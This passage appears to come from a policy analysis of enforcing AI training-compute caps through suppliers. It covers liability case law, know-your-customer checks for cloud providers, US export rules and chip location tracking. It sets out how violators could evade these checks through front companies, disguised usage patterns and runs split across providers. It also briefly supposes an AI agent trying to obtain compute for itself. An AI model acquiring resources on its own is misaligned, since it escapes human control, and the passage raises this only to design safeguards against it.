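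Strict civil liability cannot cover every export rule, because some make knowledge part of the violation. Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations forbids possessing certain goods "with knowledge or reason to believe" that someone will export them illegally, but its ban on false statements to officials has no such condition. The November 2026 rule on data centers also depends on knowledge, so a supplier that does not know a site will serve the restricted companies needs no license under it and cannot be penalized, even civilly, for supplying the site without one.

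An AI agreement could lose strict liability in the same way if it bars providers from "knowingly" supplying an illegal run. The issue could also arise under the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend US export controls to rented compute.

### What US courts require of suppliers

Without a specific duty, a regulator or an injured person would have to rely on general doctrines about helping someone else break the law. The US Supreme Court has narrowed these doctrines in three rulings since 2023. Each ruling concerned a different statute and none dealt with compute, but the reasoning in all three would help a cloud provider.

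Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) summarizes the earliest of the three. The family of a man killed in an ISIS attack on a Turkish nightclub sued social media companies under a law that covers anyone who knowingly gives terrorists substantial assistance. The Supreme Court unanimously required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The family alleged that the companies knew ISIS supporters used their platforms, but not that the companies gave those users special treatment.

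In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc., et al. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's suit against seven American gun makers. Mexico argued that the companies knew some dealers were selling to traffickers and kept supplying them. But the companies sold to dealers through distributors, and Mexico's complaint did not name the dealers at fault. The Court treated the companies' failure to police dealers as inaction, which rarely counts as aiding a crime "absent an independent duty to act".

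Those words matter most for an AI agreement, because a statute can create such a duty. *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, also analyzes the ruling as one about failure to act. The comment starts from the problem that companies have little incentive to reduce harm to outsiders when the harmful activity is profitable.

A supplier can still be liable if it actively supports a suspicious buyer. The justices contrasted the gun makers with a mail-order pharmacy that, in a 1943 case, had sold a small-town doctor at least 300 times as much morphine as a typical physician bought. The pharmacy offered him discounts, used high-pressure sales methods and carried on despite warnings from law enforcement. A cloud provider would be in a similar position if it lent engineers to the front company and offered it a larger cluster after a regulator's warning,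 whereas the provider in the example merely failed to check.

The most recent ruling protects suppliers even when they have received warnings. In *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), the Supreme Court overturned a decision holding the internet provider Cox liable for its subscribers' music piracy. A jury had awarded the record companies $1 billion. Over about two years, Cox had received 163,148 notices linking its subscribers' connections to infringement. The record companies pointed out that Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement in that time, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified.

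Seven justices held that a provider is liable for contributing to copyright infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way. The plaintiff must show that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Knowledge alone is not enough. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule too narrow. She described a customer who tells an internet provider that a more scrupulous competitor has just cut him off for piracy. Under the new rule, the provider could sell him a connection without risking liability. An AI developer whose account was closed by one cloud provider could likewise turn to another.

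Rented accelerators have many lawful uses, so a provider that neither encouraged an illegal run nor designed its service for one would be safe under the *Cox* test. Copyright law also holds a company vicariously liable if it profits directly from an infringement it had the right and ability to supervise. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that an appeals court cleared Cox on this point because subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online. A cloud provider charges by the chip-hour, so it looks more exposed. But it would earn the same from a lawful customer of the same size, and courts would first need a binding limit on training to apply.

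None of this rules out an ordinary negligence suit. Mexico's claims were mostly for negligence, and they failed because a special statute protects gun companies, but not cloud providers, from such suits. But American courts are generally reluctant to impose a duty on one company to control another's conduct, and a private suit requires a plaintiff who has been harmed. A training run that exceeds a cap may injure nobody until the developer uses the model, and by then it is too late to prevent the run.

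An AI agreement would therefore need each participating state to write the supplier's duty into its own law. The *Cox* majority noted that when Congress wants to make one party liable for another's wrong, it ordinarily says so expressly. The statute should make the supplier's own failure the offense, such as failing to identify an owner, review usage or stop a run at the cap. If it penalized only "aiding" the developer, regulators would again have to prove intent.

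### When suppliers turn away too many customers

A duty strong enough to worry suppliers can make them refuse lawful business. If the provider in the example keeps 30% of its rent as profit, it earns about $12 million from a large customer and risks a $400 million fine. Under strict liability, it would do best to refuse anyone with more than a 3% chance of being a violator. If 100 customers each carried a 4% risk, it would refuse them all, turning away about 96 honest customers along with four violators. New companies and foreign research groups might suffer most, because a provider knows less about them.

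Fear of liability can also discourage useful work. Cunningham reports that auditors have long resisted taking on fraud detection, and that lawyers have resisted investigating companies before share offerings. Gatekeepers may worry that once they show they can do a task, courts will blame them for failing at it. A cloud provider might have the same worry about software that detects training runs. A fixed procedure can address this worry by requiring every provider to use such software. Cunningham suggests paying rewards to effective gatekeepers as well, and an agreement could give providers a share of the fines that result from their reports.

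**Capped penalties.** A lower maximum fine gives providers less reason to refuse customers. If an AI agreement used the export-control formula of twice the value of the transaction, the provider would risk about $83 million and could accept customers with up to a 15% chance of being violators. The $50,000 check would still reduce its expected fine by about $660,000 per customer, so the provider would keep making it, but a more expensive inspection might not be worth the money. A cap also makes it less likely that one deceived provider goes bankrupt and thousands of innocent customers lose their services.

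A safe harbor lets a provider know in advance what will protect it from liability. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 offered one to internet companies that, among other conditions, adopted and "reasonably implemented" a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. An earlier court denied this protection to Cox, an internet provider, because it had not reasonably implemented its policy. A safe harbor has little value where a provider would not be liable anyway. Cox's lawyer conceded to the Supreme Court that the safe harbor would do nothing under the liability rule the Court later adopted. An AI agreement would therefore need to impose a duty on providers before offering a safe harbor.

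Safe harbors can also reward box-ticking. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) notes a well-known flaw of gatekeeper regimes, that gatekeepers may care more about escaping liability than about preventing wrongdoing. An AI agreement could limit this problem if its safe harbor protected providers from strict liability but not from liability based on knowledge, as defined in export-control rules. A provider that completed every form but ignored obvious signs of an illegal run would still be liable.

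The law could scale providers' duties with risk. A $50,000 check is about 0.1% of the rent on the 9,600-chip cluster but more than the whole bill for a customer spending $20,000. Providers could ask small customers for little more than proof of identity, and save ownership checks and usage reviews for those whose spending approaches the $5.6 million needed to reach the cap on H100s. That threshold would have to apply to the combined spending of all accounts with the same beneficial owner, because otherwise the developer in the example could avoid it by splitting its spending among ten front companies instead of using one.

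## Customer checks by cloud and data-center operators

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sets out an early, detailed procedure for providers that have to match their checks to the size of the customer. It is adapted from the know-your-customer (KYC) rules that require banks to identify their customers, assess the risk, keep records and report suspicious activity. Microsoft had already called for something similar in AI. The scheme is still a proposal. The closest binding law is a US export control that has required foreign data centers since November 2026 to find out who owns and controls their customers.

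Heim and colleagues divided the provider's work into four roles: securing models and data against theft, keeping records, verifying who customers are and what they are doing, and enforcing rules by restricting access. Airlines already do much the same when they keep passenger records, check identities and deny boarding.

### The steps of a check

Consider again the front company that wants 9,600 H100s for 90 days, supposedly to run a chatbot.

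The provider would first determine whether the order is large enough to check. Egan and Heim wanted a threshold in total operations, because providers can calculate these from the chip-hours they bill. They suggested starting at the amount used to train the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. In 2023 that threshold would have covered only a handful of models. An AI agreement with a cap of 10^25 operations would need to start its checks well below the cap, or they would begin only after the customer had broken it.

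The customer then identifies itself by supplying its name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and lists of directors and senior managers. The provider compares these with government registries. Egan and Heim also wanted providers to confirm that a legitimate legal entity is behind each account, in case an AI agent tries to obtain compute for itself. The front company would probably pass these checks, because a shell company's papers can be genuine.

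The customer check is more likely to fail on beneficial ownership. Egan and Heim borrowed the US Treasury's definition, which covers anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or owns or controls at least 25% of it. Five nominees with 20% each would fall below the ownership threshold, so the provider would have to find out who controls the company, which registries seldom record. Egan and Heim expected some help from a US requirement, due to begin in January 2024, that companies report their owners to the Treasury, but the Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025.

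The provider also asks what the compute is for and who the subtenants are, if the customer plans to sublet, so that it can rate the risk. Egan and Heim proposed that the government define high-risk profiles and that providers report any customer that matches one. The front company would match the profile for unclear funding and might have to explain where its money came from or lose access. It would not match the profile for requests far beyond what leading models need, because leading developers now use many more than 9,600 chips.

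Most of the other profiles concern links to a "country of concern", such as a director's affiliations or large flows of data to that country. These made sense in a proposal about American national security but would work badly in an AI agreement, because a violator could be a domestic company with no foreign links. Rival states are also unlikely to sign an agreement that treats each other's nationals as suspects.

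Providers continue checking customers after they sign. Egan and Heim suggested warnings when a customer has used 50% and 80% of the threshold. If the threshold were the cap itself, the front company's cluster would reach 50% on about day 15, 80% on day 24 and the cap on day 30. The second warning would leave only six days to investigate a chain of offshore owners, so there is good reason to check ownership before the rental starts. Orders this large usually involve negotiation with a sales team, which gives the provider time for that check.

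When a customer's usage triggers a warning, the provider should question the customer before cutting off service. Egan and Heim noted that developing a model can take two to four times as much compute as the final training run, because developers experiment first. A customer planning a lawful run of 4 × 10^24 operations might therefore use as much as 1.6 × 10^25 in all. If the AI agreement caps each run, the provider has to distinguish one long run from many short ones.

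Providers would keep records of the customers they refused as well as those they served, so that an investigator could trace a developer from one provider to the next. Egan and Heim propose cutting off a customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks. They would also let the regulator order a provider to pause or end service to a customer that breaks the rules. A pause is less harmful than ending service because developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so an honest customer could resume where it left off, though each idle day on the example cluster would cost about $460,000 in rent.

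### What usage data reveal

The provider can do most of this monitoring without reading the customer's code or data. Its billing records show which chips the customer used and for how long, and the original order shows how the chips are networked.

Chip-hours give an upper limit on the number of operations. The front company's 9,600 chips would reach 10^25 operations in 12 days at full speed, or in 30 days at 40% utilization. Invoices don't show utilization, so a provider that relied on them alone would have to either stop lawful runs early or trust the customer's account of how busy the chips were. Most servers report chip utilization, which can narrow the range, although a customer with full control of a machine may be able to interfere with the reports.

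The daily pattern of use also helps distinguish steady training from a chatbot's fluctuating load. Egan and Heim thought network traffic might do the same, but left this to future research.

A developer could make training look like a chatbot's daily load by slowing it at night. If it halved the load for eight hours out of every 24, the 90-day run would take 108 days and cost about $8 million more in rent. That is a modest price for a developer that expects billions from the model, so the daily pattern alone is weak evidence that a customer is honest.

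Reinforcement learning also blurs the distinction between training and inference, because the model learns by making many attempts at a task and having them scored. Generating the attempts is inference, and it can account for much of the computation. A provider that looked only for the traditional pattern of training could miss such a run. Counting all of a large customer's operations would catch it, but would also flag every popular chatbot. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, since most customers use either very little compute or a great deal, but they were writing about model development and did not address large-scale inference.

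Some agreements would need information that usage data cannot supply, such as whether a customer ran a required safety test. Heim and colleagues thought customers could eventually prove such facts, without revealing anything else, through "confidential computing", in which the hardware shields data from the provider even during processing. The versions sold today mainly reduce what the provider can see. An AI agreement could still allow confidential computing for large customers, as long as chip-hour counts and hardware readings stayed outside the shielded part.

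### Privacy and trade secrets

Customers give cloud providers some of their most valuable information, and providers promise not to look at it. Egan and Heim expected a strong industry backlash against any scheme that broke this promise, and pointed to Apple's 2016 dispute with the FBI over government access to a locked iPhone. They therefore proposed limiting the scheme to information the provider already has for billing and filling orders.

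That answers the objection about code and training data but only partly answers the one about trade secrets, because the size and timing of a training run are commercially sensitive. If a start-up's compute use triples, a competitor could guess that a new model is coming. The provider already knows this and may itself be a competitor. Google, for example, rents compute to AI developers while training its own models. Reporting adds the risk that the information will spread to a regulator and perhaps to other providers. A scheme can reduce that risk by having providers report only to the regulator, and only about customers above the threshold. It could also bar the provider's own AI researchers from seeing the reports.

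Collecting personal data creates a separate problem. Egan and Heim's checklist includes home addresses, dates of birth and government identity numbers for key staff and owners, which a thief could use to do a lot of harm. The exposure is small when the checks cover a few dozen very large customers, but it would be much larger if a government required them for everyone who rents a server.

### How US law came to cover rented chips

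For years US export rules did not cover remote computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in January 2009 that they did not apply to providing computing capacity over a network. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to law firm Wiley Rein's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Bureau also did not regard software on American servers as exported as long as foreign users could not download it.

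The opinion became far more important in October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, because a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could still rent one. Egan and Heim nevertheless opposed a general ban on renting to Chinese customers, partly because a provider keeps control of the chips it rents out. They also feared that a ban would take business from American providers and encourage China to develop its own supply. They preferred to require a license only when a company on the US Entity List, which names foreign parties subject to special export restrictions, wanted compute above the threshold.

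Customer identification developed separately, out of concern about hackers. An executive order of January 19, 2021, told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed these rules in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024). By then, Executive Order 14110 had also called for providers to report foreign customers that trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted the government to include domestic customers, which an AI agreement would have to do.

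The i2Coalition (2024), a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, objected to the 2024 proposal. It argued that the definition of a covered service lacked "a coherent and rational scope", that the proposal gave too little guidance on what a "risk-based" identification program required, and that it ignored who actually has access to customer information in the market. The last complaint is fair wherever a reseller deals with the customer. A rule limited to very large AI clusters would avoid much of the complaint about scope.

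No final version of the proposal appears to have taken effect. Revoking Executive Order 14110 ended the plan for training reports but left the 2021 order on identity checks in place.

In January 2026 the House passed Representative Lawler's Remote Access Security Act to address the gap left by the 2009 opinion. The vote was 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The Senate had not yet passed the bill when the Commerce Department issued its own interim rule in November.

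### Section 744.24

The new rule regulates the chips and does not declare that renting out compute is an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) puts the license requirement for data centers in a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. The restricted companies are those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). Officials decide applications case by case.

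The section also covers chips already installed. Export law has long treated a change in a controlled item's use or user within a foreign country as a "transfer", which can require its own license. Under the new rule, a data center in Norway that bought its chips for local customers would need a license before giving a Chinese company access above the threshold. The requirement applies to whoever holds the chips, even if the holder had no part in the original purchase.

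| Who needs a license | When | What brings the duty into effect |
|---|---|---|
| A company that exports chips or sells them on | Before the shipment or resale | It knows the site will provide more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies |
| The data center's owner or operator, or another party making the transfer | Before the use changes | The site is about to begin providing that much |
| A data center that already provided that much before the rule | Within 90 days, by February 17, 2027 | It wants to continue the service |

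Knowledge has the same meaning here as elsewhere in export control, and includes awareness that something is highly probable. A chip seller must therefore ask a data center about its customers, and the data center must ask its customers about their owners. The seller is in the weaker position because it must judge at the time of sale how someone else will use the chips for years afterward. The data-center operator knows its direct customers but may not know whom they sublet to, and the rule also covers indirect access.

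The ultimate-parent test stops a Chinese company from avoiding the rule by renting through a subsidiary in, for example, Malaysia. The same test has applied to chip sales since November 2023, as the Bureau confirmed in guidance reported by Quartz (2026). But a Singapore company owned by a private individual in Shanghai has no parent company, so it might fall outside the license requirement even though its beneficial owner is in China. The Bureau nevertheless expects due diligence to cover direct and indirect ownership or control by "persons" in the restricted countries, which would reveal the individual.

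The exception for "commercial recommender systems" will be hard to police. A restricted company needs no license for this software, which chooses products or posts for users of online shops and social media, because the Bureau considers it less of a security threat. However, a retailer could rent 5,000 chips for recommendations and train a language model on them at night. The data center would have to tell the two workloads apart using only the usage data described above.

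The rule also seems not to cover chips that stay in the United States, since no export takes place that would need a license. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule materially narrows the Bureau's old position on remote access without fully overturning it. A Chinese company that rents from a data center in Virginia may therefore still benefit from the 2009 opinion, though the Remote Access Security Act could close that gap.

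Parts of the rule may change. The Bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster calls some of its claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. The rest of the rule covers foundries and exports to five countries that the Bureau considers at high risk of diversion. Under separate conditions in place since January 2026, exporters seeking approval to ship H200 chips to China must describe the buyer's KYC procedures and list any planned remote users in certain countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

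### What 760 chips can train

The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, about an earlier rule that the government has since rescinded, equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end AI chips, which implies the same score per chip.

TPP multiplies speed, in trillions of operations per second, by bit length. If the customer trains with 16-bit arithmetic, 12 million TPP is therefore 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second (12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion). At 40% utilization, the customer gets 3 × 10^17 operations per second.

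| Size of run | Time at the threshold, 16-bit | Time at the threshold, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 386 days | 193 days |
| 10^26 operations | 10.6 years | 5.3 years |

Newer chips do not shorten these times, because the limit is on TPP and fewer of the faster chips fit under it. Lower precision does shorten them, because an 8-bit operation counts half as much toward TPP as a 16-bit one. The customer can therefore perform twice as many per second without exceeding the threshold. The 8-bit figures assume that utilization stays at 40%, which may be optimistic.

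The American threshold is therefore low enough that a customer staying below it at a single site could not practically complete a run of 10^26. Such a customer could still reach 10^25 in about a year at 16 bits, or six months at 8 bits. The run in the example is three times that size and would take more than three years at 16 bits.

TPP measures how fast a customer can compute, while Egan and Heim's threshold measures how much it has computed. A customer that rents 9,600 H100s for one day has more than 12 times the threshold amount of TPP but performs only about 3% of the operations the cap allows. An AI agreement could use both measures. A provider can check a limit on speed when it takes the order, and a running count of operations would catch a customer that rents a smaller cluster for longer.

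A speed limit also gives the landlord of a colocation site a power level above which to check tenants. On the earlier estimate of 12 to 15 megawatts for 9,600 H100s, a group of 760 needs roughly one megawatt. A landlord could ask every tenant above that level what chips it is installing and who will use them. Many would be running ordinary servers, which a few questions would confirm.

### A customer with several providers

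Some bank customers break large cash transactions into smaller ones to stay below the reporting threshold, a practice called structuring. Egan and Heim expected AI developers to try the same with compute.

The front company's owner needs 3 × 10^25 operations. If the owner split the work equally among seven providers, each would supply about 4.3 × 10^24, which is below a 50% warning set at 5 × 10^24. But each would still be renting out nearly 1,400 chips, well above the American speed threshold. To stay below that threshold too, the owner would need 13 providers with about 740 chips each.

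Section 744.24 deals with part of this problem by counting "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. That plainly covers a provider that connects its own buildings. Whether it covers 13 unrelated providers linked only by the customer's own software is less clear, and those providers might not know about one another.

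A developer would much rather have its chips in one well-connected cluster, because splitting a run makes training technically harder. But some training methods let each site work alone for long periods between exchanges. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte. Sending it once an hour needs a steady 2.2 gigabits per second, which is ordinary for a large cloud customer. So the traffic between sites would not reliably reveal that a developer was splitting a run, although the training might be less efficient.

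Providers could compare their customer lists, but in the United States this might raise antitrust concerns because competitors would be exchanging commercial information. Egan and Heim were somewhat encouraged by an earlier statement from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that a well-designed scheme for sharing information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise such concerns. They recommended official guidance on the point and suggested that Congress could also provide legal protection.

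They also suggested private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. Two providers could use it to learn that they both serve a particular owner. The method works only if the same identifier appears on both lists. A developer that used a different front company and a different nominee for each account would produce no match, so the method's usefulness depends on how well the providers check ownership.

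Reporting to a regulator is simpler. If every provider reported each account that passed 10^24 operations, together with its beneficial owner, the front company's owner would need at least 30 accounts to stay out of the reports. But the reports would also include many more honest customers, because 10^24 operations can cost as little as $560,000 at $2 an hour.

A national regulator would miss accounts held in other countries. Egan and Heim proposed an intergovernmental body for compute, modeled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the global standards for banks' know-your-customer (KYC) rules. Such a body could align countries' rules and share information about risks, but it would depend on each member to make its own providers report.

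## Customer checks by chip sellers, server makers and foundries

A developer that fails a cloud provider's checks can try to buy its own chips. The seller can refuse the order, but it loses most of its control over the chips once it ships them, whereas a cloud provider can stop service at any time during the rental. The seller may also never deal with the user directly, because chips are often sold through server makers and distributors.

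Suppose the front company from the earlier example gives up on renting and orders 1,200 servers, each with eight H100s, from a distributor in Malaysia. The distributor has the buyer's papers, but the server maker knows only that a regular customer has placed a large order. These companies' current duties come from US export controls, which are meant to keep advanced chips away from certain countries and users. Those duties don't limit how much computation a buyer uses in a training run, so an AI agreement could borrow the methods but would have to change what sellers look for.

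### Warning signs before a sale

In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security published a list of red flags for sellers of advanced chips. One is a customer that had never received such chips before October 2022, when the United States first restricted their sale to China. Another is a customer that will not say clearly who the final user is. A third is a data center that cannot show it has the power, cooling and space to run what it has ordered.

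A seller that notices a red flag has to resolve it before shipping. If it ships anyway, officials can use the red flag as evidence that the seller knew where the chips were going, under the broad definition of knowledge in export-control law.

The date of a customer's first purchase is weak evidence, because many honest AI companies did not exist in 2022. Checking the site is more useful, because a large power supply takes a fraudster much longer to arrange than a new company. The front company's servers would draw 12 to 15 megawatts, so the distributor could ask to see the contract with the electric utility, and a warehouse with a one-megawatt connection would fail the check. The check would not catch a developer that installs the chips where it promised and then uses them to break a cap.

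Nvidia is two sales away from the front company, so it depends on the distributor to ask these questions. It has more influence over neoclouds, newer cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, because they need its next generation of products. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that Nvidia requires the names and capacity needs of a neocloud's customers before it allocates any chips. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia has also told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. Nvidia has not published the customer-list requirement, so outsiders can't tell how strictly the company applies it.

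### Conditions on older chips for China

Under the January 2026 rule, US officials consider applications to sell a chip to China case by case if its total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule covers older accelerators such as Nvidia's H200, which has a total processing performance of about 15,800 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second.

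The seller must give details of the buyer's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures and remote users, and certify that American customers will not face shortages. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips to confirm their performance. The total processing performance of a product the seller ships to China may not exceed half of what it ships to American customers.

A seller can check that last condition from its own invoices, without judging anyone's honesty. But the condition does little to prevent a particular training run. If Nvidia shipped 400,000 H200s to American customers, it could send up to 200,000 to China, enough for about 20 clusters of 9,600 chips each. A volume limit would work better in an agreement that capped each country's total stock of chips than in one that capped single training runs.

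Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under these licenses, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), so there may never be much evidence of how well the conditions work.

### Why foundries now have to check designs

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, found silicon made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC inside an AI accelerator from Huawei. US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. The silicon appeared to have been ordered through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied doing business with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and notified the American and Taiwanese governments.

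TSMC had the design throughout production and could have used it to estimate the chips' computing power, but the design did not show who would use them. Checking the customer's name against the US Entity List would have cleared Sophgo, which was not on the list at the time.

The foundry due-diligence rule of January 2025 shifted the burden of proof by requiring foundries to presume that any logic chip made with advanced technology (roughly the 16-nanometer generation or newer) is a controlled data-center chip. Such chips need a license for many destinations. A foundry can set the presumption aside if the US government has approved the chip's designer or the rule treats the designer as authorized. For other designers, the presumption no longer applies if the foundry or an approved packaging company counts fewer than 30 billion transistors in the finished chip.

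An H100 has 80 billion transistors and the processor in a recent iPhone has about 19 billion, so the count easily separates the two. The packager's role matters because a designer could order several small pieces of silicon, each under the limit, and have another company join them into one powerful chip. The packager can add up the total. The rule also left room in later years for larger chips without high-bandwidth memory, which AI accelerators generally need and many other chips do not.

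Counting transistors is a better test for a foundry than predicting a chip's use, because transistors are physical and the foundry already has the design. It also limits what the foundry could fairly be held responsible for. If TSMC counted correctly and an approved designer later sold the chips to a violator, TSMC would have no practical way of knowing.

In a November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security removed some of the ways around the presumption for designers in places where the most advanced chips need a license. It did so to gain oversight of companies that use factories in third countries. Morrison Foerster notes that the change depends on where the designer is or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Before the rule, a Chinese company that set up a design firm in Southeast Asia could have tried to rely on a packager's count.

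The change will also slow honest designers. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes the lost route through approved packagers as a fast track for orders from designers in third countries, and reports concern that Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging companies will lose business. It says the change is meant to stop Chinese companies from using shell companies abroad. A small designer with a legitimate product may now have to apply for approval or find a foundry willing to wait for a license.

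### Licenses for five more countries

The same rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The requirement also covers transfers within those countries, so the Malaysian distributor in the example would need a license even to pass servers already in its warehouse to the front company.

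Under the red-flag system, the government has to show that the seller knew something was wrong, but if a license is required to ship to Malaysia, shipping without one breaks the rule whatever the seller believed. A license requirement also makes the seller give its information to an official before the sale, when the official can still stop it.

That official may have little time to look at it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the Bureau's resources as extremely constrained and its task of stopping smuggling as almost impossible. The front company could submit a convincing application, and if the Bureau granted a license based on false papers, the distributor would have a good defense.

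Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. An American cloud provider can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without the license that a Malaysian competitor would need. The exemption makes some sense when the aim is to keep chips from China, but an AI agreement could not copy it, because the agreement would have to cover American developers too.

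Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts. The Illinois company sells Nvidia products and has a hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin supported additional safeguards but worried about "vilifying an entire region." Customers that had already passed background checks now had to go through another layer of compliance, and he could not yet say whether the company would lose business as a result.

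The Bureau also intends to watch for governments that tolerate evasion. It may respond with import restrictions or tighter license requirements for the country, and it can add individual companies to the Entity List. A distributor's carelessness could therefore lead to restrictions on its whole country, which gives the local government a reason to supervise distributors.

### Three ways to find a chip after the sale

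All of these checks happen before the chips leave the seller. Location verification would let the seller check where the chips are afterward, and proposals in Congress allow this to be done through inspections, signed statements or signals from the chip.

An inspector can visit the data center and read a random sample of serial numbers. If a tenth of the front company's 1,200 servers had disappeared, an inspector who checked 30 would find at least one missing about 96% of the time. The inspector has to choose the numbers and arrive without much notice, or the company could bring servers back for the visit. More frequent inspections would also help, because a developer that moved its chips elsewhere for the 90 days of an illegal run would have roughly a 75% chance of avoiding an inspection held on one random day a year.

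A signed statement, or attestation, is much cheaper. The owner certifies that the chips are still where they should be, and can be punished for lying. This should work reasonably well with a large cloud provider that has assets and a reputation to lose, but the front company would sign the statement whether or not it was true.

The third method uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, the chip returns it with a digital signature, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets the reply in five milliseconds, the message traveled at most 1,000 kilometers round trip, so the chip is within 500 kilometers. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometers away, so a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds.

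The owner can delay the answer but can't make it travel faster than light, so a quick answer is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow answer might mean only that the network was busy. The method also depends on the secret key that signs the answer staying inside the chip. If a smuggler could copy the key, an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur could answer while the chip worked in Shenzhen.

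*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, describes delay-based checks as one of the most promising solutions and reports that they have already been demonstrated on H100s. The demonstrations are evidence that the physics and the hardware work, but weaker evidence that the checks would work across millions of chips whose owners may be trying to defeat them.

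### The Chip Security Act

Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on May 15, 2025. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reports that it would require chipmakers to add location-verification technology to chips before exporting them. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version. The 2025 text would also require exporters to report promptly to the Bureau if they received credible information that someone had moved a chip without permission, diverted it or tampered with it.

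Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations and location signals as ways to comply with the draft. A chip using the signal method would have to report its location when it came online. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill cannot be read as requiring a kill switch, and that periodic on-site audits would accommodate data centers that are not connected to the internet.

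This much flexibility could weaken the act. If the Commerce Department accepted attestations from every buyer, the act would add little to the end-user statements that exporters already collect. Its value depends on whether officials require inspections or signals for buyers like the front company.

The bill had not become law by December 5, 2026. On December 3 Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill. Faisal reports that leaders in both chambers had already agreed and that only Scott's approval was still needed. Faisal also reports that the current version would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring. According to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), this was the first time Scott had supported the measures. Congress has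 passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the prospects look good, though negotiators can still change the text.

### Is tracking feasible?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That objection could apply to signals, but hardly to inspections or signed statements. Even on signals, the industry's position has become harder to defend.

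Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who has designed computer chips and cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately taken a different view. When he discussed technical safeguards with them, they responded "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's account of the interview. Foster acknowledged that Nvidia never put anything in writing. The company did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation, as Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) also notes.

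This is a supporter's recollection of a private conversation, so it is weak evidence. Independent experts had already told Reuters in 2025 that the technology was readily available and that much of it was built into Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's own behavior is stronger evidence than either account.

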